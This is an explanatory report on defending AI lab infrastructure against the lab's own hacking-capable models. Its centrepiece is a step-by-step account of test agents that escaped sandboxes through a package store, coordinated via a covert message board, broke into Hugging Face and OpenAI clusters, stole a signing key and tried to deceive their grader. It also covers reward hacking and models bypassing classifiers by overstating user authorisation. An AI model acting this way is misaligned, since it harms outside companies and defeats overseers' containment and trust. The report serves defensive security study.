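# Securing an AI lab's infrastructure against the hacking-capable model developed on it

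## The systems to protect and why the model counts as a threat

AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI build large language models that write and run computer code. By the spring of 2026, the strongest of these models could also find flaws in software and exploit them to gain unauthorized access, without a person guiding each step. A lab trains, tests and stores such a model on its own machines, so it has to defend those machines against the model as well as against the thieves and spies who target any company with valuable secrets. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

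Most of the defence is ordinary computer security. The difference is that an ordinary intruder has to get in first, whereas the model is already inside the lab's systems and the lab has given it tools for running commands.

### What the lab is protecting

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and anyone who copies them has the model. Labs usually have more than one copy to guard because they save checkpoints, which record the weights at different points in training. Some checkpoints would be more dangerous if stolen than the model customers use. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards.

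The training cluster is the set of linked machines on which a lab trains the model and runs it for research. The model can act on these machines during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it learns from scored attempts at a task. The lab sets up an environment, which consists of a task, the tools for attempting it and a program that grades the result. The model makes many attempts, and the training process adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. When the task is programming or hacking, the model attempts it by running commands on a real machine, so the cluster executes code that a half-trained model has just written. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a research environment that was used for both training and testing and could give a model a command line, Python, a browser and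 a way to install software.

Tests take place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which a model can run code without reaching other systems. The model's weights can stay outside the sandbox, on machines that run the model and send its commands in. For cyber evaluations (tests of how well a model finds and exploits flaws), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that the sandbox's only outside connection lead to the interface through which programs exchange text with the model. A model that escapes the sandbox therefore does not yet have its own weights, but it can start looking for them.

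Labs also use their models as coding agents, which carry out software tasks for staff over many steps. Labs can't fully isolate these agents, because their work is to read and change the lab's real code, including the code that configures its infrastructure. Anthropic found that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional methods of controlling access and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safety simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which gives some idea of the scale of use there. OpenAI restricted the use of Astra for a period before letting staff use it more widely as a coding agent.

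### A test environment in outline

In a simplified version of the environment that OpenAI described, each test run gets its own container. Programs in a container see only their own files and processes, but they share the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A serious flaw in the kernel therefore weakens the isolation of every container on that machine. The containers run inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel and provides stronger isolation. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical hardware among several virtual machines and keeps them apart.

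In this sketch, a network control outside the container blocks egress, which is traffic leaving the environment, to the internet. The model still needs ordinary software packages to do its work, so all the containers may contact one internal package store. This makes the store a shared service, a system that many sandboxes are allowed to contact. OpenAI used such a store so that containers would not have to contact public package sites directly. But the store has to fetch packages from outside, so it connects to both the sandboxes and the outside network, and whoever controls it can pass traffic between the two.

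An intruder in this environment starts with few rights, perhaps those of an ordinary user in one container. The intruder can then gain greater rights on the same system, up to those of the administrator, which is called privilege escalation, or use a connection or a stolen password to reach another system, which is called lateral movement. Intruders usually alternate between the two because each new machine may hold credentials for others, so a small foothold can end in control of a whole cluster.

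In a sandbox escape, strictly defined, the model exploits a flaw to reach systems that the sandbox should wall off. Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 do not qualify, because an outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake and the models used it. Checking the configuration before each run would catch an open connection, but it would not prevent an escape through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed.

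### Why cyber tests run without safeguards

Released models come with cyber classifiers, filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block requests or actions such as writing malware. The filters are separate from the model's ability. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricts to vetted users, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. A test with the filters on would largely measure the filters rather than the model's ability. OpenAI therefore ran ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the July incident, without its production classifiers, to estimate the most its models could do and to design safeguards to match.

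Theft is a further reason to use the score without safeguards, which measures the capability a lab stands to lose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied models with public weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It pointed out that monitoring, classifiers and user bans depend on the developer controlling access, and that anyone who holds the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A thief who stole a lab's weights would be in the same position.

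To measure hacking ability accurately, the lab has to restrain the model least in the same place where it sets the model to hacking. Anthropic adds that cyber evaluations select for persistence and for creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Repetition alone makes rare behaviour likely to occur. If one run in 10,000 leaves its permitted limits and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one run in a batch of 10,000 does so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%.

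### Attacks that serve only the task

Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, is enough to make a model a threat, even if the model is not hostile to its developer and has no plans of its own. Anthropic saw a mild case in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model learned to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty by loading its answers with disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared.

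A model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards may add harmless surplus disclaimers to its answers, but in a hacking test it may attack the systems around the test. A challenge in ExploitGym gives the model a known flaw in a piece of software and asks it to break into a target and bring back a secret string, the flag. If the grader checked only the flag, it would reward any way of getting it, including an attack on some other system that held it. OpenAI therefore has a second program confirm that the model used the intended flaw. This check keeps the score accurate, but it runs after the attempt and cannot undo an intrusion. OpenAI judged that the break-in at Hugging Face was a by-product of its models' attempts to solve the evaluation. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

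Anthropic tested whether a habit of cheating in training causes attacks on infrastructure. Its researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which cheating had occurred or was possible. They then placed it in simulations, some drawing on the summer's incidents, in which another language model faked the response to every command. The trained model tended to break out of the simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, both the lab's own and other companies'. It would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

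The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that such training can produce the behaviour. It does not show how much the training contributed to any real incident, and Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the only cause. Faulty training environments are not rare, however. When Anthropic froze and reviewed its production environments in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

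Anthropic found similar behaviour in everyday use. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. The motive makes little difference to the people who run the systems, because administrator credentials are compromised even if the model stole them only to get a better test score.

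### The model, the outsider and the insider

A model acting on its own is one of three dangers that a lab has to plan for. OpenAI includes in this category any harmful cyber action that Astra starts without an authorised user's request, and it applies the category to both internal development and the released product. A cyber evaluation generally gives a model a hard task, freedom to act and rules that are only partly enforced. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urges policymakers to look beyond misuse and ask how such a model behaves under these conditions.

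An outsider may steal the model or hijack it. Theft of the weights is permanent because the developer can't recall a copy. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. Defenders now rely on that gap, during which companies can use the stronger closed models to repair their systems. A stolen frontier model would eliminate the gap for whoever held it.

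An attacker can hijack the model without stealing its weights, either by taking over an account or by planting instructions in a file or web page that a coding agent will read. Either way, the attacker gains the use of both the model and the agent's access to the lab's systems. Planting instructions this way is called indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. About two in a thousand still succeeded, so an attacker who keeps trying could get through.

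A human insider doesn't need to steal anything or trick anyone, because some employees must be able to run models with the safeguards off to test them. An employee who meant harm could use such a model to attack the lab or someone else. Careless employees can also create this risk, and Anthropic is building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it now requires. The company has also cut the total number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights. Counting both makes sense because a dishonest employee, a thief with the employee's password and an agent running under the employee's name can all use the same permissions.

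### How far current models get in an intrusion

The model is a more serious threat as an intruder if it can carry an attack through many steps. AISI measures this ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its main range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, much as a model would after getting out of a sandbox. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

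AISI's April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish either range. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, covers a later checkpoint of the same model.

| Model | The Last Ones, complete attacks | Cooling Tower, complete attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
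| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (average 16 steps) | none | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) | none | AISI, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none | AISI, May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A score of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and GPT-5.5 had scored 2 in 10 in an earlier round, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The ranking within the table is therefore less certain than the fact that complete attacks now happen. An attacker could also afford many attempts, since AISI put the price of one full-length run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study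 that introduced the two ranges, found that more computing also helps within a single run. Performance rose steadily each time the amount of computing was multiplied, with no sign of a plateau.

The two rows for Mythos Preview are the most instructive for a lab. The later checkpoint had the same product name as the earlier one but finished a range that the earlier one could not. A lab that designs its defenses around the last checkpoint it tested may already be training one that can get past them. Leaving hacking exercises out of training would not remove the problem either. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, but it was still better at hacking than Opus 4.8, the earlier Opus model used for comparison.

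Unlike a well-run network, the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not conclude that Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. Results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reduce the doubt about whether models can do this but don't remove it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra also solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once. It succeeded every time in Irregular's short network-attack exercises but only 52% of the time in those on evasion, which suggests that it is still weaker at staying unnoticed. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets.

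OpenAI's own experts did see Astra break a hardened system. They gave it the source code of a widely used, hardened operating-system kernel, let it run up to 64 subordinate agents and offered no hints. Within 12 hours it had found previously unknown flaws and turned one into a working privilege escalation. The groups may have seen different outcomes because they differed in what they counted as hardened and how much effort they allowed the model. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its risk framework. *Safety overview* (2026) defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. The kernel result bears most directly on a lab's own sandboxes, because containers rely on a shared kernel to keep them separate.

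## How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face and OpenAI's own clusters

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of models getting out of a lab's test environment. OpenAI has published a dated account, Hugging Face has published its own, and outside researchers have read the agents' written reasoning. Each agent was a single run of a model with tools for acting on a computer. The events began in the spring of 2026, when agents started leaving files in an internal package store, and ended on July 19 with agents holding administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

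Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The package store was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Times below are in UTC.

### Notes in the package store

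OpenAI meant many of its training and test runs to have no internet connection and no contact with one another. The package store weakened both restrictions because it connected to the containers and the internet. Many workloads also logged in to it with a shared credential that let agents leave files there as well as fetch packages.

The earliest file that OpenAI has traced to an agent dates from April 20. On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task whose source material was on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make the store fetch the material on its behalf, a type of attack called server-side request forgery. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. On May 12, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note there asking any agent that found the file to upload it. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their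 own, and the store became what OpenAI calls a message board.

The agents did this without exploiting a flaw. The barrier between runs failed because they shared a service where every run could upload files and see the others' files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, point out that Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so agents could see one another's downloads even before they began writing messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

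On May 26, agents succeeded in using request forgery to reach the internet through the store. The containers' outbound traffic was still blocked, but the block did not cover requests that the store made on an agent's behalf. OpenAI's event table lists both May 26 and June 4 as the first time agents could reach any outside address they chose, so the exact date is uncertain.

On May 26, agents in an unrelated workload also went beyond the limited web access OpenAI had given them through a controlled cache. They found six Hugging Face user tokens (strings that work like passwords) exposed on the internet and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but leaked tokens and outside relays were central to that break-in too.

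In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) uses OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to date the start of training for a new "highly persistent" model to June 11. That model had access to the store and the messages earlier models had left in it. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that drove the break-in and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data between agents, rose sharply during training. By then, training had rewarded the habit of using a message board.

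### Administrator rights, an outage and a rebuild

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential to gain administrator rights over the store. The store's permission levels should have prevented this, but a previously unknown flaw in an old function for renewing access tokens let it accept a forged token and return a valid one. The attack started from a legitimate login, which the shared credential had given to many sandboxes.

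The agents then created their own administrator accounts and installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the store's server. They also used the board to exchange commands, results and credentials. OpenAI did not stop the run in response to a monitoring alert on June 27.

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and the plug-ins. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and brought a rebuilt store into service at 01:16 on July 6. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

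These repairs addressed the attack that responders had found, in which agents with ordinary rights became administrators. They also erased the message board, but only as a side effect, because the people leading the response did not yet understand its importance. Sandboxes running hacking tests could still contact a store that could contact the internet. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet existed, and rebuilding a server could not undo that training.

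### Back on the internet within two days

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on July 6. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the store came back into service, an agent loaded a page from a public bug tracker through it. OpenAI attributes the renewed access to a separate zero-day in Artifactory. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes for a later version credit OpenAI with eight flaws. OpenAI had reported both the flaw its agents exploited and others that its models found during the review.

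The message board came back the same day. Withdrawing the shared credential had not prevented this, because agents could create directories in the store without logging in, and they used the directory names as messages. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01. Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00, after its author had spent roughly seven hours creating test directories. OpenAI's time probably marks an earlier stage of the same discovery.

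On July 9, an agent working on an ExploitGym task broke out of its container and gained root access, meaning full administrator rights, on the surrounding virtual machine. A second agent did the same independently that night. OpenAI's technical report does not describe the weakness they used. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine, but OpenAI's outbound network control blocked the connection. The agent got around the control by exploiting the package store.

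OpenAI reports no case of an agent breaking through the hypervisor. The agents did not need to, because they could reach the store without doing so. Stronger isolation around each run would have made little difference to the internet access gained on July 8, because that happened before either agent had left its container.

Sending every request through the store was awkward, and on July 9 the agents found a machine outside OpenAI from which they could run scripts and send requests. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running an application for CyberGym, a hacking benchmark related to ExploitGym. The application was open to the internet and did not require a login, and agents took control of the customer's container. Modal's own platform was not compromised. The agents also found a leaked login for an account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and kept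 files there for later attacks.

### From a user account to Hugging Face's clusters

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The tokens belonged to ordinary users and let anyone holding them upload material. At that point, the agents could do only what those users could, and Hugging Face's systems were supposed to withstand hostile uploads.

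Hugging Face runs machines, called workers, that open uploaded datasets and prepare them for display. Workers should treat uploads only as data, but on July 11, at 04:38, an agent's dataset exploited a flaw in how they handled one file format. The dataset made a worker return its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Those credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. At 16:07, an agent used a second flaw, in how workers processed dataset configurations, to run commands on a worker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also traces the intrusion to dataset processing.

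After that, the agents advanced mostly by using credentials they found. Hugging Face manages its containers with Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a cluster of machines. From a compromised worker, an agent gained root access to the production machine that the worker ran on. Another stolen credential gave administrator-equivalent access to a cluster. By early on July 12, agents had shown that they could create containers with access to the host machine in another cluster. The agents alternated between privilege escalation and lateral movement, as intruders usually do, but faster. OpenAI says they went from one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours.

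The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers. They took a key to Hugging Face's private network and used it to enroll the compromised machine at Modal, which got them past the network protections around the source code. They downloaded four private repositories. On July 13, they changed one private repository and triggered its automated build, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and verified that its published software was clean.

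Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. When it disclosed the intrusion three days later, it did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on July 20, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials in the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials.

The attack had lost most of its force before Hugging Face shut it out. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, including all 11 that METR ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect an outside process ended the runs. The recorded damage is therefore a poor measure of how far the agents could have gone.

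### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that followed the rebuild. About 1,200 of them used the new message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. These figures come from Wijk and colleagues, who relied heavily on AI agents to sort the material and investigated only the period up to July 13.

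Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Hundreds of agents could see what one discovered, and agents whose runs were about to end could hand their notes to others with more time left. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to the rest. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results might help the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group got some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. A lab that estimates danger by looking at one model in one sandbox would miss this effect.

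More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began took part in it. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent declined, describing the uploads as malicious.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym test runs, or some part of the grader itself. An ExploitGym task ends when the agent submits its flag. Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no intended solution, and within hours of the first messages, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected the grader to also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to deceive that check.

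An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the grader for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate, since a record of an earlier attempt could serve either. Many agents had no clear plan and simply hoped to find something useful.

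The effort was unnecessary even as cheating, because OpenAI's July runs did not include the second check that the agents were guarding against. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated.

OpenAI emphasized a different motive. Its first statement, on July 21, described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said the models had set out to take test solutions from Hugging Face's production database (OpenAI, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver". But the same post says that many agents already had the correct flag, and that their reasoning about the grader kept them attacking Hugging Face for days afterwards. The two accounts largely agree on the facts but differ over which motive came first.

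METR's version explains more, because an agent looking only for the answer would have had little reason to continue once it had the flag. The 60% to 30% split is too rough to be strong evidence on its own. The difference matters when a lab decides what to remove from an agent's reach. Hiding the answer keys would not have been enough in July, because agents were also searching for anything that might reveal how the lab graded them.

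OpenAI's account also changed between July and August. In its first statement, OpenAI called the main model "pre-release", which suggested a coming product. On July 28, it clarified that the model was an internal prototype with no planned release. OpenAI also first said that the models had moved from machine to machine inside the research environment until they reached one with internet access. In its August technical report, it instead identifies the package store as the main way out, and treats the attacks on its own infrastructure as a separate matter that did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. The August report is the better source because it is far more detailed and OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings.

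### OpenAI's own research clusters

The outside investigation did not cover the attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure, so almost all the evidence for them comes from OpenAI. The attacks began on July 9 with the store's cache of container images, the packaged sets of files from which containers start. The store kept copies of outside images so that OpenAI's machines could fetch them locally. A machine that requested a trusted image by name should always have received the trusted contents, but a zero-day in how the store filed its copies let an agent place its own image in the cache under the name of a trusted CyberGym image.

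The agent was trying only to make its assigned target restart from the altered image, which would have given it control of the target and completed its task. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any machine fetched or ran the altered image. If another workload had requested the image, it would have run the agent's code without any further attack. METR's team also found agents trying to force their targets to restart, but none had succeeded by July 13.

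On July 13, agents took over the store a second time. They had it process a malicious software package, and a flaw made the store act on the package's contents before checking that they were safe. This let the agents run code inside the store and copy its signing key. The store signs each access token with this key and accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone who has the key can create new administrator tokens. Deleting accounts and cancelling stolen tokens, the remedies used on July 5, do not prevent this. OpenAI needed to replace the key, but did not yet know that anyone had copied it.

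Six days later, agents running another internal model used what had been stolen. OpenAI did not intend to release this model either, which came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training. In a part of the store's cache that anyone could read without logging in, the agents found the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens, all left there by the earlier activity. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the store accepted.

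Ending a test run normally removes its container but not what the run has written to shared storage. Agents had already passed on notes and techniques this way through the message board. On July 19, later agents gained administrator access from a key that earlier agents had left behind, without needing to repeat the attack that produced it or rely on a program still running from the earlier tests.

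From the store, the agents moved to the Kubernetes cluster and gained administrator access to it. They obtained tokens for the cloud systems OpenAI uses to store secrets and manage identities, and they read 956 secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that could have exposed some internal infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customer data or its products. It does not say in the report whether any of the 956 secrets could have been used to reach model weights.

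On the same day, agents noticed that the machine hosting one of the store's containers ran a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw. They adapted an existing exploit, escaped the container and gained root access to the machine. This was one of the few steps that an ordinary software update would have blocked. In the Black Hat talk, as Willison quotes it, OpenAI described a single chain from the kernel flaw, through service accounts with more permissions than they needed, to control of the cluster. The technical report instead places the kernel exploit and the reuse of the signing key in separate runs, so it is unclear how much the kernel flaw contributed to the final result.

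OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 on July 19 about unusual activity by the store's accounts. At 17:34, according to OpenAI, an agent solved its original challenge. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

The table lists the layers roughly in the order they failed. It includes the virtual machine because, although it apparently did not fail, it did not contain the agents.

| Layer | Intended function | How it failed |
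|---|---|---|
| Separation between runs | Stop agents on different tasks from communicating | The shared store let agents read what others had written; no flaw was needed |
| Package store as a gateway | Supply software packages without giving containers internet access | Request forgery made the store contact other outside addresses |
| Store permissions and the shared credential | Limit agents to fetching packages | A flaw in token renewal turned an ordinary login into administrator rights |
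| Rebuild of July 5 and 6 | Remove the intruders and close their route to administrator rights | A different flaw gave internet access within two days, and agents could still write directory names without logging in |
| Container | Confine each agent to its own files and processes | Two agents gained root access to the surrounding virtual machine; OpenAI has not described the weakness |
| Virtual machine | Keep environments apart with separate kernels | No reported breach; agents went around it through the store |
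| Outbound network control | Refuse connections to the internet | It refused a direct connection, but the agent sent its traffic through the store |
| Image cache | Deliver trusted images under trusted names | A flaw let an agent store its own image under a trusted name; no machine is known to have run it |
| Hugging Face's dataset workers | Treat uploads as data only | Two flaws exposed files and then allowed commands to run |
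| Store's signing key | Prove that the store issued a token | Agents stole the key on July 13, and it still worked on July 19 |
| Kernel beneath the store | Keep the store's container away from its host machine | The kernel had a published flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed |
| Cluster permissions | Limit each service account to its own work | Some accounts had excessive permissions, which helped agents become cluster administrators |

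## Choosing which attackers to defend against

No lab can keep out every attacker, so its security team has to decide how capable an attacker it intends to stop. That decision largely determines what security costs, because stopping an intelligence service is far more expensive than stopping a criminal looking for an easy target. It also determines which weaknesses the lab will accept. Labs have mostly made this decision with thieves in mind who want a model's weights. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 differed from such thieves because they started inside the company's systems and their goal was a better test score.

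### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for ranking attacks comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), which sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them and defines a security level (SL) to match each class. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so an intelligence service's routine operation against one lab and its top-priority operation against another can fall into different classes.

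| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable institutions, chiefly state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
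| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same institutions | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at SL4 should probably stop the attacks listed for that level, but a system at SL5, the top level, only "could plausibly" stop the attacks listed for SL5.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to get at the weights. The experts rated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, but most commented on fewer than half of the 38, and RAND published rough averages. The levels are therefore based on expert judgement rather than trials against real labs.

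RAND's security levels fit a lab's own model badly. RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and left out tampering with a model, loss of service and misuse of a lab's legitimate interfaces. Agents that take over a package store and attack another company, as OpenAI's did, would not count against a lab's RAND level unless they also reached the weights. The model also starts with access that RAND's two lowest classes of attacker lack. SL3 is the lowest level that even partly fits the model, because it is the first to cover insiders.

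RAND's classes are also based on the assumption that expert labour is scarce and expensive. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 got roughly halfway through a long network attack in a run costing about $85, and later models completed the attack. Someone with an amateur's budget can now buy some of the labour that RAND associated with professionals. An essay for IFP, a US think tank, written by some of the people behind the RAND report, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A lab that chose SL3 in 2024 to defend against criminals now has to expect those criminals to be more capable.

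The IFP essay proposes a national effort to reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins to turn that level into requirements for AI datacentres, which are meant to be updatable and to reduce developers' productivity as little as possible. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A coding agent reads much of this material in its ordinary work, so it could take valuable insights out of a lab without accessing the weights.

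Labs don't usually announce which level they have reached. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4.

### Anthropic's stated target

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 took effect in July) links a model's capabilities to the protections it needs. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. RAND's security levels appear only in the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

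The policy recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons, and for a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or sharply speed up AI progress. For the second kind of model, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that stealing the weights would not help even a team backed by a leading state cause a catastrophe.

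RAND defines SL4 as covering such a state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones, and a model able to automate AI research would be an obvious candidate for top priority. Anthropic adds that developers need to defend only against attackers outside any credible, industry-wide safety regime, but this excludes no one until such a regime exists.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that none of the policy's four threat models is about cyberattacks, even though hacking drove more of the changes in that month's report than anything else. A jump in hacking ability can lead Anthropic to restrict a model, as it did with the Mythos models, without the policy calling for stronger protection of the weights.

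Anthropic's current protections aim lower than the recommendations. Anthropic calls them ASL-3, after its AI Safety Levels, a separate scale from RAND's. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) lists the attackers they should stop: criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. The report excludes state attackers who can chain together new zero-days, and sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. The August report kept both exclusions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in that report that no frontier developer, itself included, yet meets the bar for stopping these attackers.

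The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. It covers an employee of ordinary ability whose job involves the weights. Read literally, it also covers a coding agent working with that employee's permissions.

Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and gave two reasons. In its biological-weapons scenario, the harm came from many people using a model without safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) was more likely to cause than a theft. In its automated-research scenario, the danger was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which requires no theft.

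Neither reason applies well to a model that is dangerous because it can hack. One thief with an unrestricted copy could do serious damage, and an AI system committing sabotage from inside the company is itself an insider.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic leaving state attackers out of scope while it runs an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz thinks the theft of that model would be extremely bad. Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect. ai.rud.is relays three reasons from the August report: new computing capacity comes from suppliers with uneven security, models improve faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other routes to an unrestricted model.

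Attackers far below state level have already obtained a key to Anthropic's models. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got the key by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach weights or customer data. The contractors appear to belong to neither of the excluded groups, so Anthropic does plan for attackers like them.

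### Whether the model counts as an attacker

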